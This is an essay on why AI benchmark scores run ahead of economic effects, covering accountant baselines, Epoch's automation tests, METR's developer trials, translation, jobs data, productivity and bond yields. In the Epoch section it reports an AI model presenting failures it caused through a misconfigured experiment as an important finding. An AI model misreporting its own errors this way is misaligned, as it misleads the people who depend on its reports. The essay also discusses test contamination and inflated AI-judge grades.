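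GDPval covers well-paid, mostly digital occupations, and the Remote Labor Index covers jobs that a client can hand to a stranger, so neither percentage is the share of all work that AI can do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise. But they think even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

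### Whose score counts as human level

GDPval compares AI with the work of experienced professionals. Other tests use people who have less experience or who work under more unusual conditions. In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluation, announced that AI now outperforms junior accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, averaging five and a half years' experience, to do simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark.

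Each accountant had four tasks based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, and the best scored about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

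A score of 37% can't be a fair measure of how well accountants do their jobs, because a company whose accountants got most of their month-end figures wrong would soon be in trouble. One of the people who wrote the tasks said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. Mercor had also designed the original tasks to defeat AI models. They contained hidden requirements that built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin most of a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to get only 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

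On the same tasks and with the same 12 people, AI could be said to have overtaken accountants in spring 2025 or many months later, depending on which accountant it is compared with. OpenAI's o3 passed the average in spring 2025. GPT-5, released that August, scored about 69%, above the expected mid-level score but below that of the best person in the study.

Mercor's cost comparison has a similar weakness. It puts the cost of each criterion met at $0.21 for Opus 5 and $10.35 for an accountant, or 49 times as much. But the accountants' figure includes the time they spent on criteria they missed. If they had met every criterion in the same number of hours, their cost per criterion would have been roughly $3.80, or 18 times the model's. The model would still have a large advantage, and this lower ratio is more relevant to a firm whose accountants normally get their figures right.

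Barton is cautious about the larger claim. The tasks tested attention to detail and following instructions, which models are best at, and left out talking to clients and working out what to ask. The study was meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but Opus 5's perfect score left no room for improvement. Mercor has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its tests, though a result that makes its benchmark look too easy does not obviously serve that interest.

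Comparisons between models and people depend on what is measured as well as on which people are chosen. The human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 games is a number of actions, so a model can reach it regardless of how long it thinks or how much the computing costs. Mercor compared accuracy, time and cost. An employer would want to know all three, and also how the person performs with AI, since few accountants will keep working without it.

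Human baselines may soon be impossible for some tests. Barton writes that teams of experts now spend tens of hours building some benchmark tasks, and that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. Any human baseline on such a test would be a team's score, which would depend on how many people the organisers could afford.

### What a score of 65% means

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work and published the results as the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed and use the same kinds of tools as the staff, and Epoch graded them on the criteria it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

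Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knows the subject has to find such an error before the rest of the report is useful, and that may take nearly as long as rerunning the experiment.

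Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, models can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. The 65% figure therefore doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing Epoch's work.

Equal gains in a score need not bring equal gains in usefulness. Suppose a piece of work has 20 criteria, and a client accepts the work only if it meets all of them. If a model meets each criterion independently with probability $p$, the chance that the client accepts the work is $p^{20}$.

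| Average score | Chance of acceptable work |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An improvement from 65% to 90% makes little difference to the client, while one from 95% to 99% more than doubles the amount of usable work. Real criteria are not independent and some hardly matter, so the true curve is less steep. But the pattern helps explain how a model could improve on a test for years without replacing anyone, and then become useful quite suddenly.

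The size of a gain also depends on the mix of questions. If many are just beyond one model's reach, the score will rise sharply with a slightly better model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for Astra. The score for converting printed string quartets into digital notation rose from 0.19 to 0.84, while the score on OpenAI's internal design tasks rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. A point on one test has no fixed relation to a point on another, so these figures can't establish that Astra improved nine times as much at automation as at design.

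METR measures task length by the hours a human expert would need. This works reasonably well for programming, but human hours are a poor measure of difficulty for AI across remote work as a whole, even though an hour is the same unit in every field. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving computer game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

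### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same code can be tested automatically and judged by a person. SWE-benchVerified gives a model a real fault from an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The model passes if its corrected code passes the project's tests. In practice, a maintainer also has to agree to merge the change into the project.

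METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by AI systems from mid-2024 to late 2025, according to The Decoder. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human work too. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, daily.dev reports. Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly fix the fault.

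METR does not treat this result as a fixed limit on what the systems could do. A human programmer whose change is rejected gets comments and tries again, but the AI systems had no such chance. The benchmark also measures first attempts, so comparing its scores with this result is fair, though the comparison may understate what the systems could do with feedback.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. In coding benchmarks, OpenAI found tests written to check for one specific change instead of every valid solution, so a model could fail with code that a maintainer would welcome. For the systems METR studied, errors in the models' favour were clearly the larger problem.

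### Controlled trials of AI help

Most people use AI as an assistant, so its effect on their work matters at least as much as what it can do alone. The most-discussed trial is METR's experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers chose 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

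The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), which is a reason to doubt surveys of how much time AI saves.

The trial seemed to contradict METR's own recent benchmark results, which gave evidence that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours (METR, 2025). METR worried that readers would now conclude that AI was useless. Both results can be true. A benchmark task comes with everything the model needs and is checked automatically. The developers in the trial had to read and correct whatever the model wrote, and they had less to gain from help because they already knew their projects very well.

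Two of the researchers stressed to Fortune that the result covers a small, specialised group at one moment. The models used in the trial are also old. According to Dubach, the model from the time of the trial managed tasks of about 60 minutes on METR's measure of task length, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 719 minutes in February 2026.

METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

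| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a gain, but neither rules out a loss. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to him without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working slowly less attractive.

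The original trial may have had the same bias to a lesser degree. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown was measured on the tasks for which they needed AI least.

TFD (2026) tested this idea on the newer data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The overall gain was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI helps, even if they exaggerated how much. The missing tasks were presumably those with high expected gains, so including them would have raised the average.

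Methods without a control group have produced much larger estimates. METR (2026) analysed the records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. It estimated that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. The researcher who did the analysis considers this an upper limit on the true gain, since people choose to use AI where it helps most.

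Saving time on a task is also different from producing more value. METR (2026), in a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it by hand might have taken days, but the researcher would probably never have built it without AI, so the gain is only the value of the display rather than the days of work.

Coding is also only part of a software developer's job. Dubach puts it at 25% to 35% of the work. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI halves that, the whole job takes 15% less time, and reviewing the extra code may use up some of the saving.

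### Why scores run ahead of work

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and economic effects. Researchers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models with a particular test in mind. Real work also requires knowledge of its context, and clients need reliably good results. The evidence for these explanations varies greatly in quality.

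Easy grading is the best-supported explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work. The maintainers' review shows its effect on code, and an experiment on the Remote Labor Index shows its effect on other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer models, the judge still produced roughly the right ranking, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. If the organisers had used this cheaper judge for the public results, GPT-5.5's score would have been nearly three times too high. The judge had the same weakness as the AI models doing the work, since noticing a fake picture of a bathroom requires opening the design software and looking at the design model behind it.

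Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores partly reflect training for the test. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have already seen the old software flaws in ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Familiarity with the old flaws could explain part of these drops, but the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two versions may award credit slightly differently.

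Missing context clearly mattered in METR's first trial, where the developers knew things about their projects that no model had read. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch let the models look for context and they still did badly at tasks that need judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style, but it designed a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

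Reliability matters most when mistakes are hard to see. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. That is reliable enough for a chart that an employee can check at a glance, but it would not be for an experiment in which a wrong setting could be mistaken for a discovery.

In a survey by Epoch AI, people kept about two-thirds of the AI output they used at work with at most minor edits, revised another 27% more heavily and mostly redid 5%. Workers choose which jobs to give to AI and learn to avoid those it does badly, whereas a model taking a benchmark is tested on every task in it. This difference helps reconcile the survey with Epoch's benchmark results, because a model that fails most complete projects can still save its users a lot of time.

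### Whether the gap is closing

Performance on real work has improved quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to have AI do his job, and it failed every task he set. By October Epoch had removed chart-making from its tests because models could do it. Dropping a task that models have mastered lowers the average score, so the 65% average slightly understates their progress.

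Some of the improvement came from the test set-up. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. An employer could do the same, so the gain is real, but the older models might have scored higher with the same help.

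Falling costs make capable models more practical to use. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, than GPT-6 Astra had in September, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A company can therefore run three attempts for less than it used to pay for one, although a person still has to pick the good one.

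The July results on the Remote Labor Index predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored 17.4% and Astra 41.4%. Nobody can convert that difference into an automation rate for freelance projects, but a rate of 15.8% is probably too low for the best models at the end of 2026.

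## Jobs, productivity and investment after the crossings

A model that does well on freelance projects or office tasks has no economic effect until employers use it. The parts of a job that it can't do then limit how much employers gain, so even an accurate claim about what a model can do may come years before any visible change in jobs or output.

### Why economic change can lag

Suppose a unit of output takes a worker one hour, and AI takes over a share $s$ of that hour at no cost. The worker still needs $1-s$ hours for the rest, so output per worker rises at most by a factor of

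$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

| Share of the job that AI does | Greatest possible output per worker |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times as much |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The last few tasks in a job to be automated raise output far more than the first ones. Automating the first 90% of the job multiplies output by ten, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by ten again.

AI is seldom free or instant, so actual gains will be smaller. If it only halves the time needed for 30% of a job, output per hour rises by about 18% (1/0.85 = 1.18). The national effect is smaller still. If AI does 30% of the work in jobs that make up a fifth of all working hours, it saves 6% of the country's hours. That could raise productivity by about 6.4%, or 0.6% a year if the gain is spread over ten years.

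The formula also assumes that people can hand over some tasks and keep the others. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu doubt this for most jobs, which they describe as bundles of tasks that have to go together. The magazine's main example is radiologists, who still have to sign the report.

Another reason for delay is that employers have to reorganise work before a new technology raises productivity much. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until around 1920. Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one large motor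 and kept the old system of shafts and belts. Factories gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this often required a new building, and owners were reluctant to abandon the ones they had.

A third possibility is that the technology is not yet good enough, whatever its test scores. The three explanations predict different things.

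| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI can't yet do the work reliably | Little gain, even for employers who use it heavily and reorganise |
| Other tasks limit the gain | Modest gains for users, rising sharply once AI does nearly the whole job |
| Employers have yet to reorganise | Costs first and gains later, with new companies ahead of old ones |

### Driverless cars

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the agency that had held the speech recognition contests, offered prizes for driverless vehicles to help meet that goal. In the first race, in March 2004, no entrant completed eight miles of the desert course.

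In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles completed a course of about 60 miles on a closed air base in California, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry won. The vehicles in the 2007 event had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

Waymo, a Google company, opened paid driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. That was 15 years after the desert race and 13 years after the race in traffic. The armed forces did not come close to the 2015 goal.

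Poor reliability explains much of this lag. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive, so a race of 132 miles shows almost nothing about whether a car is as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far test cars would have to go to show that. If deaths happen at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. For 95% confidence this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

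$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If $r$ is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, about two million times the length of the desert course.

Driving also shows that a high value of $s$ can save no labour. A taxi that handles 99% of its miles without help still needs a driver on board for the whole trip if nobody can predict when it will need help with the other 1%.

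The races partly caused what followed. Google started its driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team. Cheaper sensors and better neural networks would probably have led to driverless taxis eventually even without the races, but the races brought together many of the engineers who built them. The link between the races and the driverless car industry is much better documented than the one between AlphaGo and China's AI policy.

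### Machine translation

Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its program translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for machine and human translations. This is a weak standard, because a small enough test will miss a real difference.

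Other researchers disputed the result within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the machine and human translations. They had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. A program that translates one sentence at a time can give the same person or company two different names, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice. Toral and colleagues (2018) pointed out that about half of the Chinese test material had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations were better.

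Machine translation was already affecting translators' work. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American local labour markets that used Google Translate to different degrees between 2010 and 2023. For each extra percentage point that use rose, translators' employment grew by about 0.7 points less. Employment in the occupation still grew, but the paper estimates that the country would have gained over 28,000 more translation jobs without the rise in use.

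Pay for interpreters and translators also rose more slowly than prices and other workers' pay. In official American wage data, their median pay rose 19%, from $49,930 in 2018 to $59,440 in 2024, while the median for all workers rose 28% and consumer prices rose about 25%. Their pay therefore lost roughly 5% of its purchasing power. The data may understate translators' losses because they exclude the self-employed, who do much of the translating, and include interpreters, whose spoken work was harder to automate. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey.

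The 2018 crossing was a poor marker for any of this. Google had moved its free service to neural networks in late 2016, and customers who only wanted to understand a web page or a product description did not need a translation as good as a professional's. Translation became useful to them well below human parity, as was true of predictions for some of AlphaFold's users.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

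Forecasts of AI's overall effect on jobs and productivity vary widely. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

The most discussed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

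They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

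Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's model Claude mainly to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people used it more as an assistant. That pattern is hard to explain by high interest rates or the end of a hiring boom, and is the study's best evidence that AI played a part.

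The result is much weaker after allowing for education. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Allowing for | Difference in employment growth | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
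| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

After controlling for education, the difference is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. Alternatively, AI may affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that either explanation could be true. They also report that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

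The employment gap does not look like a response to particular crossings, because it widened fairly steadily while scores on a leading test of software engineering jumped from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. If AI was responsible for the gap, employers were reacting more to tools they could use, and perhaps to what they expected next, than to any one result.

### The Danish records

American payroll data show which jobs AI could affect but not which firms use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers both. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and customer support staff.

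Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the pay and hours of chatbot users and similar non-users had changed since chatbots arrived. The average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction by December 2024. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large time savings. Employment did not change differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use either.

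But chatbots had changed the work itself. In workplaces that encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and gave training, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour is about 14% of a normal Danish working day, so by the formula above, saving one could raise output by at most 16%. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking what a chatbot had written.

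Humlum and Vestergaard see this as the early stage of a reorganisation like those that came with earlier technologies. Their findings also fit a simpler explanation, that chatbots in 2024 were not very useful. Workers tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Later years could help distinguish the two explanations, because if firms were reorganising, those that invested early in chatbots should pull ahead even without better models.

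#### Where the two studies conflict

Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that had not. If AI was replacing young workers directly, one would expect the fall to be concentrated where employers used it.

Something else may therefore have reduced hiring in these occupations in both countries. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are plausible causes, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the American gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. The Danish comparison could also miss a real effect of AI. A firm that has not adopted chatbots may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI. Comparing it with a firm that has adopted chatbots would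 then show no difference, even if AI had reduced hiring at both.

The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, in December 2024, when AI models were much worse at working alone. Danish data for 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test of whether adopters cut their hiring first.

Karger and colleagues review other studies with equally mixed results in a Chicago Fed paper that collects forecasts and does not measure employment. One study found that employment in the American industries most exposed to AI had lagged since late 2022, while wages there had not fallen. Another found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

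AI's effects are hard to isolate because nobody assigned it to firms or occupations at random. Firms that adopt it early are often better managed or growing faster, and the occupations most exposed to it differ from others in education, pay and scope for remote work. ChatGPT also reached almost every country at nearly the same time, which left no unaffected economy for comparison.

### Call centres

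In January 2018, Alibaba's Luo Si expected his reading program to affect customer service jobs, among others. Global call-centre employment kept growing until December 2023 and has since fallen by 5.3%, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls in the 70 quarterly figures since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

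Revelio Labs also compared employment in call centres with employment in other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. The two moved together before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or fell while other office work continued to grow. A general slowdown would have affected both, so the cause must be more specific to call centres. AI chatbots are the obvious candidate, but customers were also moving from telephone calls to apps and websites.

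People who leave call centres seldom move up. Of those who change occupation, about 11% find work in technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half of those who change occupation go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Reports from the Philippines seem to contradict the global fall. The outsourcing industry there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding in late 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) also reports rapid growth in call centre employment overseas.

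Both can be true, because the global decline began in high-income countries. If American companies close call centres at home and open smaller ones in Manila, the world total falls while the Philippine total rises. The Philippine figure also covers other outsourced work, such as accounting and software. But Revelio Labs found weakness in middle-income countries too, so relocation doesn't explain the whole difference.

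The decline is still small compared with what executives predict. The chief executive of TaskUs, a big outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

### Productivity

If AI let people produce much more in the same time, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should rise. U.S. labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But a single quarter is weak evidence. The bureau first estimated 3.6% for that quarter, and the estimate rose mainly because statisticians revised their figure for output.

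| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The rise from 1.5% to 2.3% is weak evidence of an AI effect, because the later period began three years before ChatGPT and 2.3% is close to the long-run average. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and other economists at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effects on national productivity and jobs have been small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

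The information sector, which includes software and data companies, is the best candidate for an early effect of AI on productivity. Its productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Software companies were early and heavy users of AI, so a gain would plausibly appear there first. But many of them cut staff in 2022 and 2023 after overhiring during the pandemic, which would raise output per worker even without AI.

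Even a large productivity gain in one sector has a limited effect on national growth. If a sector produces 6% of national output and its productivity grows five percentage points faster than before, national growth rises by about 0.3 points, which is less than many ordinary revisions to the quarterly figures.

Companies are more confident that AI raises productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors, although its effects aren't clear in national data. Executives have a reason to mention it, since investors currently reward companies that seem to be using AI well. They may also be right about their own firms, while most other firms have changed little. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing fast but that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

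### Revenue and investment

AI companies' revenue has responded much faster than productivity. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, nearly twice what forecasters had expected.

Such growth has little effect on national statistics, mainly because the three companies' revenue is small relative to the American economy, which produced about $31 trillion in 2025. Their $30.4 billion was about 0.1% of that. If their revenue had tripled again in 2026, it would have reached only about 0.3%.

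National accounts also subtract what a business buys from what it sells. If an insurer spends $1 million on AI and sells the same insurance at the same price, the AI company's extra sales don't add $1 million to the country's output. For output to rise, the insurer has to produce more or free workers to produce something elsewhere. A smaller complication is that measured output can miss the benefits of free use. A student may benefit a good deal from an hour's help from a free chatbot without adding anything to measured output.

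Revenue is therefore good evidence that people find a product useful, or expect to, but it doesn't measure how much the product improves their work. Hospitals paid for Watson, for example, and some AI revenue comes from companies that are only trying the technology out.

AI's clearest effect on the national economy has been on investment. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in spending on data centres and their chips, which has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that this spending pushes interest rates up, although lower housing investment has so far offset the pressure.

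Companies build data centres partly for existing customers and partly for ones they expect. The boom has created construction jobs and raised electricity demand, but it is not yet evidence that AI makes other industries more productive, because companies will have built the data centres even if customers gain less than investors hope. Benchmark results may have contributed to the boom by making investors more optimistic.

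### How bond markets react to new models

Economists can look for this optimism in financial markets. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds over technology shares, which can rise simply because investors expect the company to make more money. Government bonds have no direct connection with AI, so a change in their price is more likely to reflect beliefs about the whole economy.

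A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it to maturity, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The simplest theory predicts that good news about AI should raise long-term yields. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. People who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save.

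Andrews and Farboodi found instead that bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%, which is a lot for such a heavily traded asset.

To check whether this was luck, they picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around them. In windows of 15 trading days on each side, falls as large as those around the real releases were rare. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect, was 0.039 after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30-day windows it was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

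They then used Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, to sort the releases into two groups. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around releases in the first group, which makes it more likely that the market was responding to news about AI than to other events that happened at the same time.

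There are several ways to explain why yields fell:

- Investors may have expected slower growth in what people can afford to buy. In a simple model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.
- They may have thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, had become less likely.
- AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds.
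- Faster growth may make it easier for the government to repay its debts, which makes its bonds safer.

The first two suggest that investors expect lower growth or less upheaval, while the last two are compatible with a boom. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which is right. The market's reaction therefore doesn't even show whether investors expect AI to make most people richer.

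The size of the effect is also puzzling. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, yet ten-year yields were slightly higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Some of the falls may have faded after six weeks, or other news may have pushed yields up by a similar amount.

The choice of models may also matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. All the main models in Andrews and Farboodi's list are closed, though the two researchers found similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models.

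A change in bond yields in the weeks around a release can't measure the model's economic impact, because hardly any employer has had time to use it. It reflects a change in investors' expectations, which can be wrong. IBM's shares rose to a record after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The change in yields also can't be attributed to a benchmark crossing alone, because companies usually publish dozens of scores with a new model, along with its price and features, and investors react to all of them at once.
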